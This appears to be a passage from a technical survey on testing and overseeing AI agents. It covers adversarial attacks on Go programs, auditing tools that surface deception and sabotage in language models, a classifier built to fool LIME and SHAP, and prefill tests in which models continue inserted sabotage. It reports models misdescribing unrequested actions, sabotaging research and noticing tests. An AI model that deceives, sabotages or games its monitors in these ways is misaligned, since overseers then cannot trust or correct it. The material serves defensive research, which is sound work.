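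The true failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would find one failure in 10,000 runs on average, and would find none 36% of the time. With the new density, about 5,025 of the 10,000 runs start from awkward poses and about 50 of those fail. The estimate is $50 \times 0.0199 / 10{,}000$, or 0.0000995, which is 1% below the true rate because it leaves out the very rare failures from ordinary poses.

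It may seem more natural to sample in proportion to $f$ itself. Any density that covers all the failing conditions gives the right answer on average, so the aim is to minimise the variance. When failures are rare, the variance is very nearly proportional to

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This sum equals the overall failure rate under both random testing and sampling in proportion to $f$. In the example, sampling in proportion to $f$ would use 99% of the runs on awkward poses. Failures from ordinary poses would almost never appear, but each one would count as about 100 failures. Uesato and colleagues prove that sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{f}$ gives the lowest variance. The sum is then $Z^2$, which is about 25 times smaller in the example. If the starting condition fully determined the outcome, $f$ would always be 0 or 1 and so equal its own square root, making the two ways of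 sampling the same.

Uesato and colleagues counted the runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. The estimate took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, a 14-fold reduction, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, a 34-fold reduction. These reductions are smaller than those for search because a search needs only one failure, while an estimate has to reflect every common way of failing.

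Better estimates also help in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because they never failed. The new method soon exposed the weaker versions and selected one that was over three times as reliable as the one random testing chose. More testing can also separate language models that look equally safe. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely response to each harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B seemed exactly as safe as Llama-3.1-8B. When they took 10,000 samples per request, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer to 64% of the requests, ten percentage points fewer than Llama.

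### Failures the predictor has not seen

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions. Suppose the humanoid in the example also starts from a third kind of pose in 0.1% of normal runs. The finished agent falls from it 10% of the time, but the weaker versions almost never did, so the predictor treats it as an ordinary pose. This raises the true failure rate to about 2 in 10,000. Only about five of the 10,000 test runs will start from the new pose, and there is a 61% chance that none of those will fail. If none do, the estimate will still be about 1 in 10,000, and nothing in the results will show that it is half the true rate.

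Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and mention some things that reduce it. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger, and their humanoid predictor also gives higher estimates for poses unlike any in its training data. An overseer can also run random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the testing needed. Angell and colleagues take a similar precaution by mixing some of the original model into their unsafe one, so that every response the original could give remains possible. A finite batch of samples can still miss a kind of failure.

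The method's estimates agreed with those from very long random tests, which is the best evidence that it covered the failures in these two tasks. The random test for the humanoid took 20 million runs, and an overseer who could run that many wouldn't need the method.

The adversary also can't leave the normal distribution of starting conditions. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues took starting poses from another trained agent's runs and excluded runs that ended in a fall, to make sure an agent could recover from every pose. The search therefore can't show what happens if the humanoid starts in a worse position or someone pushes it. On the dry board from the introduction, every run starts in the same cell, so this adversary would have nothing to choose and would never find the fault in row 1.

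### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself, so its normal games are between copies of KataGo. The opponent is part of a program's environment, and a different opponent can steer the game into positions that self-play never produces.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights. The first version won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

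The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found an unrelated weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's strength depends on its number of *visits*, a measure of how far it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it plays much better than the best humans, but the new adversary won 95.7% of games against it. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary is not a strong player in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

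KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. A monitor based on the agent's own confidence would therefore have raised the alarm too late. A HIGHLIGHTS summary, which ranks moments by the agent's value estimates, might also have left out the moves that decided the game. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

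### What the defences removed

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions the adversary had found. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started with a ring attack already under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later tested stronger versions of this defence, along with two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, to check whether KataGo's architecture caused the weakness.

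The table compares how earlier and newly trained adversaries did against each defended program. The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Earlier adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% (4,096 visits) |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
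| More training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single digits | 81% (512 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Training the program on positions an adversary had found worked well against that adversary, but researchers could usually beat the defended program again by training the adversary further. In the third row, this further training took only 8% as much compute as the defence. Most of the new attacks also used rings, but with a different ring size or arrangement of stones inside. To a person, these differences are minor and each attack is about equally easy to stop. The defensive training had therefore removed particular instances of the weakness without removing the weakness itself.

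Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stop KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. After the nine rounds, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. A different adversary, from the final round of training, won 42% even at 65,536 visits, but it had used 26% as much compute as the defended program, compared with under 5% for the first. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences.

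### AI agents that search for misbehaviour

For language models, the adversary is often another language model, as in Anthropic's tool Petri. Researchers write short "seed instructions" describing what they want to investigate. An auditor model turns each one into a simulated conversation with the target model, and also simulates the results of any tools the target uses. A judge model then scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read.

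Anthropic first released Petri in October 2025, after running 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The audits elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 instructions and ran each with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target. In these audits, Grok 4 sometimes took a significant action nobody had asked for and then misdescribed it when questioned. The newest Claude and GPT models in the comparison rarely deceived users. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

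Petri's scores do not measure how often a model would fail in deployment, because nobody knows how often Petri's scenarios would occur there. Uesato and colleagues knew the distribution of starting conditions in normal operation, so they could correct for their choice of which ones to test. Adding more scenarios that invite deception to Petri would raise a model's average deception score even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models with each other.

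Other searches start from a named behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains models to find varied inputs that bring it out. A language model judges whether they succeed, and the paper warns that the investigators may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the behaviour is very rare, almost every attempt fails and the investigators have little to learn from, which is the problem Uesato and colleagues faced. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, describe their solution in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. They sample from a second model to calculate a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs, which gives the investigator a smoother reward.

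Measuring a behaviour can be quick, but someone has to think of it first. Using a tool called Bloom, Anthropic took a few days to create tests for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction, and ran them on 16 models.

### Checking a search with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how much a search misses by training models to have hidden behaviours and checking which ones the search finds. In 2025, one of Anthropic's auditing agents found 7 of 10 such behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test made up of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and has extra training that makes it less likely to disclose it when asked. An investigator agent questions the model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The run counts as a success if any guess is right.

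| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% |

The best tool used a second model to write many varied prompts for the target. Feature dictionaries made little difference. Results depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool had a success rate of over 80% on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but it helped much less with models trained on examples of it.

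Overall averages also hide differences between behaviours. The Petri summaries increased the number of runs in which the investigator detected excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 with chat alone to 41, but reduced its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the default seed instructions mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Several searches with different starting points should therefore cover more than one longer search.

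In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seed instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five models correctly.

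The agent's summary report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always flagged the individual transcripts that showed sabotage, but their scores were lost in averages over thousands of transcripts. Linear probes miss short attacks in very long inputs for a similar reason. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so part of the apparent coverage gap came from how the agent summarised its evidence.

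This test was easier than auditing a model that hides its intentions. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal anything, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing models that hide their aims or behave well when they notice a test.

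More realistic scenarios can help with the second problem but may also make the search less sensitive. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions and added a classifier that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the opportunities for misbehaviour had become less obvious and some models missed them. IT Brief reports that Petri 3.0 can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in deployment.

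### What a found failure is worth

An overseer can use the failures an adversary finds to correct an oversight tool directly. If the adversary reaches row 1 of the dry board, the overseer can record what the agent does there and add it to the surrogate's fitting data. For a probe, activations from the transcript of a failure can serve as a positive example. Researchers can also use failures to work out where to look inside a network. Wang and colleagues compared two Go positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a complete ring. KataGo's activations for the two positions were similar in layer 25 but clearly different in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels, so they are a reasonable place to start building a monitor for this weakness.

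Failures found by importance sampling can also be used to test a monitor. In the two-pose example, 10,000 runs produce about 50 failures, while random testing would need about half a million runs to produce as many. The share of failures that the monitor misses is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\,c_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t\,c_t},$$

where $w_t = p(x_t)/q(x_t)$ and $m_t$ is 1 if the monitor raised no alarm in run $t$. If it misses 5 of the 50 failures and all of them came from awkward poses, the estimate is 10%. The Go adversaries' games have no such weights. A win rate of 47% measures how KataGo does against that opponent, but doesn't show how often it would lose an ordinary game.

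An overseer who refits a monitor on the failures an adversary found also needs different failures to test it on. Holding out a random sample of the original failures isn't enough, because failures from the same adversary tend to be alike. Tseng and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem for agents by training new adversaries separately from those used in the nine rounds. The defended program usually beat each adversary it had trained against, so testing it only on those would have made the defence look successful, but the separately trained adversary won 81% of its games.

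The equivalent test for a monitor would be to refit it on failures found by one search and score it on failures found by another, ideally a search that adapts to the refitted monitor. The Gemini probes give a reason to expect poor scores, since redesigning them for long inputs did little to stop attackers who adapted.

Repairs to language models themselves look somewhat more promising. Anthropic had Claude develop training methods for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations, using public benchmarks to measure progress. The best methods also improved the models' results on Petri and on benchmarks that Claude had not seen, which is evidence that the repairs extended beyond the examples used to develop them. But the Go defences failed against adversaries trained to beat the defended program, which is a harder test than a withheld benchmark. Anthropic also notes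 that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, as the false zeros in the tests by Parulekar and Liu showed. How much a clean result should reassure an overseer depends on how often the search finds failures that are there. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and a search that detects 58% of such behaviours and never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to

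$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%.$$

With a detection rate of 35.5%, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls only to 6.7%. Both figures assume that a real hidden behaviour would be as easy to find as the planted ones. If the search can't detect the real behaviour at all, the chance stays at 10% however many transcripts the search produces.

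## Changing the state or the starting point

An overseer who controls the simulator can put the agent into an unusual state directly. On the dry board from the introduction, every recorded trace stays in row 3. If the overseer starts the agent on a random cell where it still has a move to make, there is a one in six chance (5 cells out of 30) that it will start in row 1, stay there and miss a goal it could have reached.

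### Taking over someone else's game

Witty and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this kind on the Atari game Amidar. The player walks around a grid of 88 line segments, scoring the first time it covers each one, and the game ends when it touches one of five enemies. Their agent was a deep Q-network, which takes the last four screens as input and selects the action with the highest estimated future reward. They wrote their own version of the game so that they could move the player, enemies and segments directly instead of altering pixels.

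They produced off-policy states in three ways:

- **Random actions.** The agent played for 100 to 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed normal play.
- **Human play.** Four people played 30 games each. The agent took over at points between 100 and 900 steps into 75 of the recorded sequences.
- **Another agent's run.** The agent took over partway through a game played by one of five other agents, which differed in network size or training.

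Legal moves led to all of these states, so they are reachable. They may not all be off-policy, though. Witty and colleagues warn that two agents may play so similarly that one agent's states are ordinary for the other.

### Edits that no play could produce

The unreachable states came from editing the game before the first move. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, so no sequence of moves could produce a state in which an enemy is ten steps ahead of it. A game that starts with a full segment is also in an unreachable state, because no segment can be full before the player has moved.

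An edit might simply make the game harder, so they also trained a separate agent on each edited version. The table shows how much reward these agents earned compared with the original agent in the original game.

| Edit | Reward of an agent trained with the edit |
|---|---|
| Add a line segment | 94% |
| Move the player's starting point | 90% |
| Fill one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
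| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The first four versions are clearly playable. Removing enemies should make the game easier, so the 14% probably means training went badly, which makes it a poor benchmark for the original agent.

### What the Amidar agent did

In their main example, filling one segment cut the original agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the board closer to completion. When they filled segments or moved the player, the agent mostly stood still and often did not cover a single segment before the game ended.

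They also compared the agent's estimate of its future reward, $\hat v(s)$, with the reward it went on to earn, $v_\pi(s)$. In the normal game, the error $\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$ was small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the estimate was always too high, and the overestimates were largest in the conditions where the agent earned least. As with KataGo, a monitor that relied on the agent's own estimate could have raised no alarm while the agent was failing.

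Activations in the network's last layer were a better predictor of poor performance. The agent did worst in states whose activations were far from those of its training states. This supports using a detector of unusual activations, though such a detector still misses unfamiliar states whose activations resemble those of familiar ones.

More varied training helped. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the original agent after taking over from humans and in all the edited games. It also did better in every other test. When an enemy had moved, it scored nearly as much as the agent trained for that situation. Training for longer slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar states. The Amidar results come from a single game and one type of network, but Suau and colleagues later found a similar benefit from random actions in their mazes.

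### The agent's error and the tool's error

The Amidar experiments measure the agent's failures, so an overseer has to measure an oversight tool's error in the same states separately. Suppose a surrogate predicts that the agent will always walk to the nearest unfilled segment. If the agent stands still after an edit, both the agent and the surrogate have failed. But a surrogate that predicted the agent would stand still would have perfect fidelity even though the agent loses the game, and it would be wrong if the agent played on successfully.

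It helps to change one thing at a time when comparing the surrogate's fidelity in edited states with its fidelity in normal play. A state from a human game may differ from the agent's usual states in the positions of the player and enemies and in which segments are full, so a wrong prediction there could have several causes. If fidelity falls after moving an enemy but not after filling a segment, the overseer knows which kind of data to add.

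### Evolving the starting point

Witty and colleagues chose their types of edit by hand. *REACT* (2024) describes a search for starting positions that lead to unusual behaviour, and Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extend it with more experiments. The method works like breeding:

1. Choose ten starting positions at random and write each one as a string of bits.
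2. Run the agent from each position and give the run a fitness score.
3. Make new positions by combining the bit strings of high-scoring ones and by flipping single bits.
4. Run the agent from the new positions, then keep the ten with the highest fitness.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 40 generations, then show a person the ten final runs.

The fitness score uses three quantities. *Local diversity*, $D_l$, is the share of all positions that the run visits. *Certainty*, $C$, is the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took. *Global diversity*, $D_g$, is the distance between the run's path and the most similar path in the collection, scaled by the largest possible distance between two positions. The fitness of a run $\tau$ is

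$$F(\tau) = D_g(\tau) + \min_{\tau'} \sqrt{\big(D_l(\tau) - D_l(\tau')\big)^2 + \big(C(\tau) - C(\tau')\big)^2},$$

where $\tau'$ ranges over the other runs in the collection.

Suppose the collection has one run, which visits 8 of 81 cells with an average certainty of 0.95. A new run visits 24 cells with an average certainty of 0.60, and its path is 0.2 away on the scaled measure. The square root comes to about 0.40, and adding the 0.2 gives the new run a fitness of 0.60. An exact copy of the first run would score 0. Runs score higher for being different, so a hesitant run scores well only if the others are confident. The formula doesn't use the agent's reward, so the search finds failures only when they also look unusual.

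In the first test, an agent learned to cross an empty grid from one fixed start, and the researchers stopped training soon after it began reaching the target reliably. It still mostly did well from random starts, but it never reached the target from some of the evolved starts. Altmann and colleagues report that random search sometimes missed the starts from which the agent stood still.

This grid has only 81 possible starts, so an overseer could try them all. For the robot arm in a later experiment, the encoding allows about 134 million starts, so a search is necessary.

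### What REACT's fidelity scores measure

Altmann and colleagues give a set of runs a higher score when its rewards vary more widely, with more weight on longer runs. They call this score fidelity, but it is unrelated to how well an explanation matches an agent. The table compares the evolved starts with random ones and with those from a search that tried to maximise this score directly.

| Agent | REACT | Direct search | Random starts |
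|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, early in training | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, partly trained | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, fully trained | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT did best on both grids and on the early robot arm policy. For the two more mature arm policies, searching for the score directly worked better, and REACT did slightly worse than random starts. Altmann and colleagues suggest that a well-trained arm behaves so consistently that changing its starting position has little effect on the outcome, in which case a low score is a good sign about the agent.

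On the grids, the direct search oddly scored lower than random starts on reward variation, the measure it was trying to maximise, even though it begins from random starts. Altmann and colleagues think the search lacked diversity. Whatever the cause, its poor scores there don't show that reward variation is a bad target, because the search failed to increase it.

Even with the fully trained arm, REACT's runs covered noticeably more of the workspace than the others. That could help an overseer see how the arm behaves at the edges. But Altmann and colleagues judged the runs by these scores and plots, and did not test whether watching the runs helps people predict what an agent will do.

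### States that may never occur

The main objection to all of these edits is that the agent may never reach the states they create. A fault that appears only when an Amidar enemy is ahead of its timetable will never lower the agent's score in the real game. Fitting a tool to such states can also make it less accurate on the states the agent does reach. Suppose half of a surrogate's fitting data comes from edited states, and its decision tree has room for one more branch. One possible branch would correct mistakes on 2% of the normal states, and another would correct mistakes on 10% of the edited ones. The fitting method picks the second because it fixes five times as many errors in the data. If the edited states never occur, that branch is no use, and the surrogate is still wrong on the 2% of normal states that the first branch would have corrected.

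A state that is unreachable today may still occur after a software update or a change of users. Witty and colleagues recommend basing edits on the variation expected in deployment and keeping them small. Their own edits also show something about what the agent learned, because a player that understood Amidar would cope with one filled segment. Random actions, human play and a second policy that takes the agent somewhere new (see "Steering the agent to new states with an exploration policy") reach only possible states, though some of these may be too unlikely to matter.

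### How unrealistic inputs misled LIME and SHAP

Research on explaining ordinary classifiers shows how badly unrealistic inputs can mislead an explanation. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods that explain a single decision, such as a refused loan. They make many altered copies of the applicant's record, ask the classifier $f$ about each one, and fit a simple model $g$ to the answers by minimising

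$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x'$ is an altered copy, $\pi_x(x')$ gives more weight to copies close to the original record $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. LIME alters a record by adding random noise to every entry. SHAP replaces some entries with values from a set of typical records. Both methods can produce records of people who could not exist.

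Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this weakness. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies, then used it to switch between two classifiers:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One experiment used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The classifier $f$ rated every African American defendant as likely to reoffend and everyone else as unlikely to. The harmless-looking $\psi$ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. On held-out real defendants, the combined classifier built to fool LIME always agreed with $f$. Yet LIME ranked the made-up feature as the most important in every case. For one defendant, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight on the made-up feature went from 0 to 0.42.

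The attack was less effective against SHAP. SHAP's explanations ranked the made-up feature first for 84% of the defendants, and the classifier designed for the attack gave the same prediction as the racist classifier for only 91% of them. When $\psi$ used two made-up features instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of cases.

LIME's explanations described reasonably well how the classifier treated the altered copies, but they were wrong about how it treated real people because hardly any of the copies resembled them. This is the coverage gap in reverse, since the fitting data had plenty of strange cases and too few normal ones.

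The trick depends on detecting the copies. When Slack and colleagues used weaker detectors, both methods correctly identified race as the most important feature. The obvious defence is therefore to make the copies more realistic. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) gives the example of an altered record that pairs a large house with a low price, which an attacker can easily spot as artificial. It replaces LIME's random noise with models that generate more plausible records, and reports that the deception then stops working.

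*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead detects the attack by looking for anomalies in the classifier's responses, and its defence reduced the attack's effect on several real datasets. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered records are more realistic. The defence does not cover an attacker who uses the attack only some of the time.

Slack and colleagues built their deception on purpose, but an agent can also behave differently in artificial states without anyone intending it, as the Amidar agent did when it stood still in edited games. An overseer who fitted a surrogate mainly to those games would conclude that the agent hardly moves.

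### Continuing a transcript the model did not write

Testers change a language model's state by changing its text. In a technique called *prefilling*, they write turns in the model's voice and then let the model continue. They can use this to test what an agent would do halfway through an act of sabotage, even if nobody has seen it start one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, reports two tests of this kind. In the first, an audit by Anthropic, an AI investigator inserted whole harmful turns into a conversation to see what the model did next. In the second, outside testers gave models a run in which an AI research agent had already taken small actions to compromise safety research. The table shows results from the second test for an early version of Mythos Preview and two older models.

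| | Mythos Preview (early version) | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively continued the sabotage | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Of those, reasoning did not match the output | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Mentioned that this might be a test | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

A later version of Mythos Preview continued the inserted sabotage in 7% of cases. When no sabotage was inserted, the testers never saw Mythos Preview compromise the research. Anthropic called the greater susceptibility disappointing but considered it a fairly narrow weakness. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to prefilling.

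The 7% rate covers only runs in which the testers had already started the sabotage, so it doesn't show how often the model would sabotage anything in deployment. If the model started an attempt once in 10,000 runs and continued its own attempts at the same 7% rate, about 7 runs in a million would contain a continued attempt. Nobody knows how often it would start one, and the testers caution that models may never reach these situations in real use. They still consider the test worthwhile because it checks whether a model reports and repairs sabotage it comes across.

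### Do models recognise the text as foreign?

If a model can tell that someone else wrote its earlier turns, it may refuse to continue sabotage that it would have continued if it had written those turns itself. The test would then make the model look safer than it is, much as the switching classifier looked fair when tested with LIME.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless preferences, since a model might deny writing a harmful turn just because it is harmful. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and, for each model, kept those it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn.

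Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the inserted text was, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. The strongest prompting they tried raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%.

Noticing an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. When the inserted text opened the reply, Opus 4.5 noticed it but went along with it in 28% of trials. When the text was in an earlier turn, the model returned to its own preference without noticing the insertion, also in 28% of trials. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. A low continuation rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model recognised the test, because the model may just have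 a strong preference against sabotage.

In 88% of cases where the inserted turns showed seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 said it had not written them. This figure is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts that the model had really written, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct. On ordinary coding tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some other models were more likely to say they had written a transcript if the task had succeeded.

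The software running a test can also reveal the test to the model. One tool added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for thinking the text was not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the messages.

To compare models fairly, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in fixed conversations. The best model, Opus 4.6, distinguished original turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers asked 14 models just to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected to a replaced turn unprompted, and they rarely did. Silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a replacement, because models that could identify one when asked usually didn't mention it. Similarly, in the sabotage tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned testing in only 0.5% of runs, but it was right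 80% of the time when the testers asked it to distinguish real deployment transcripts from ones made with the same software.

Testers can reduce these clues by removing stray formatting and imitating the model's style, which made models less likely to identify the insertions. They can also include untouched transcripts to measure false alarms. An overseer who wants to fit an activation probe to the results has a further problem, because the activations depend on the inserted text even if the probe reads only the tokens the model wrote after it.

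An opening taken from a closely related model should be less foreign to the model being tested. In part of its audit, Anthropic takes real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or earlier versions of Mythos Preview behaved badly, and has the new model continue from there. These situations really occurred, which answers the objection about impossible states. But they cover only the ways the older models failed, and Anthropic acknowledges that a new model that behaved equally badly in different situations would look better than it should.

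## Steering the agent to new states with an exploration policy

An overseer who edits a state by hand may create one that could never occur. An *exploration policy* avoids this because it moves the agent with ordinary legal actions. Frost, Watkins and colleagues tested the idea in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, with a user study to check whether the extra coverage helped people. Their procedure has four steps:

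1. Run the agent in its usual environment and pause it at a random point.
2. Let the exploration policy choose the actions for a fixed number of steps.
3. Return control to the agent and record what it does for the rest of the run.
4. Show people videos of these recordings.

Suppose the agent pauses at (2, 3) on the dry board from the introduction, and the explorer moves it diagonally down twice. The agent resumes at (4, 1), walks along the bottom row and misses a goal it could still have reached. If the explorer picks uniformly at random among the 24 reachable cells from which the agent can still move, three of those cells will expose this fault, so it will appear in one recording in eight on average. Ten recordings have a 74% chance of including it at least once.

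The timing of the handover affects whether a failure is informative. If the agent pauses at (4, 3) and the explorer moves it down twice, it resumes at (6, 1), where no policy could reach the goal. A failure from there is not evidence about the agent's competence, so the overseer also needs to check that the goal was still reachable when the agent resumed.

### Which changes the method covers

Every state shown this way is reachable, because the agent was in a reachable state when it paused and each legal action leads to another reachable state. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) state the general rule in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that no interaction with an environment leads out of its reachable set. They count any state with a non-zero probability as reachable.

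The same rule limits what exploration can reveal. Frost and colleagues assume the agent's policy stays fixed and consider five ways deployment might differ from training.

| Change at deployment | Should exploration in the old environment help? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have reached before | Yes |
| The agent starts somewhere it could not have reached | Probably not |
| A wall disappears, but the agent's internal representation hardly changes | Yes |
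| Actions have different effects everywhere | Probably not |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | Yes, for what the agent does afterwards |

Only the first row has experimental support, because the user study changed only the starting position. The ice in the Frozen T-Maze is an example of the last row. An explorer in the ordinary maze could move the agent from the upper path to the lower one and reveal that it then picks the wrong goal, but the overseer still wouldn't learn that ice would appear.

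### Why aim for a uniform spread

If the overseer knew the distribution of states the agent would start from in deployment, the explorer could aim for the same distribution. The agent would then behave in the recordings as it would in deployment, provided the environment worked the same way. Overseers rarely know that distribution, so Frost and colleagues aim for a uniform distribution over the reachable states.

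The error bound from "Why a good fit on normal traces says little about other states" gives another reason for this choice. Suppose someone fits a surrogate to states that occur with frequencies $d(s)$, and the target could turn out to be any single state. The ratio $C$ for a target consisting only of state $s$ is $1/d(s)$, so the worst case is

$$C_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{\min_s d(s)}.$$

With $N$ states, the smallest this can be is $N$, which a uniform spread achieves. It is 24 for a uniform spread over the board's reachable cells with a move left, and infinite for the agent's normal traces. But the minimum grows with $N$, so the guarantee weakens as the number of states increases.

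### What people learned from the recordings

The user study took place in a small grid world with four connected rooms. Frost and colleagues hard-coded the exploration policy, which picked a reachable state at random and moved the agent there. The experiment therefore tests whether varied states help people, but not whether a learned explorer could find such states in a harder environment.

The participants were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each watched ten recordings and answered ten questions. One group saw random normal runs, another saw runs containing critical states (here, those where the agent was most certain what to do), and a third saw what the agent did after exploration.

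In the first task, the agent had learned to succeed from the top-left room but usually failed from the room used in the test. Participants saw the agent in the test room and had to pick which of three videos showed what it actually did next. Of the other two videos, one showed a policy that always succeeded from that room, and the other showed a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from various points in all four rooms.

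| Recordings shown | Picked the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random normal runs | 4.0% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 14.6% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| After exploration | 36.4% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

In the first task, people who watched the normal recordings got about 4% of the answers right, while guessing would have scored 33.3%. The recordings were accurate, but they misled people about a room they had never seen the agent in. People had watched the agent keep reaching its goal, and one of the false videos showed exactly that. Frost and colleagues also noticed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

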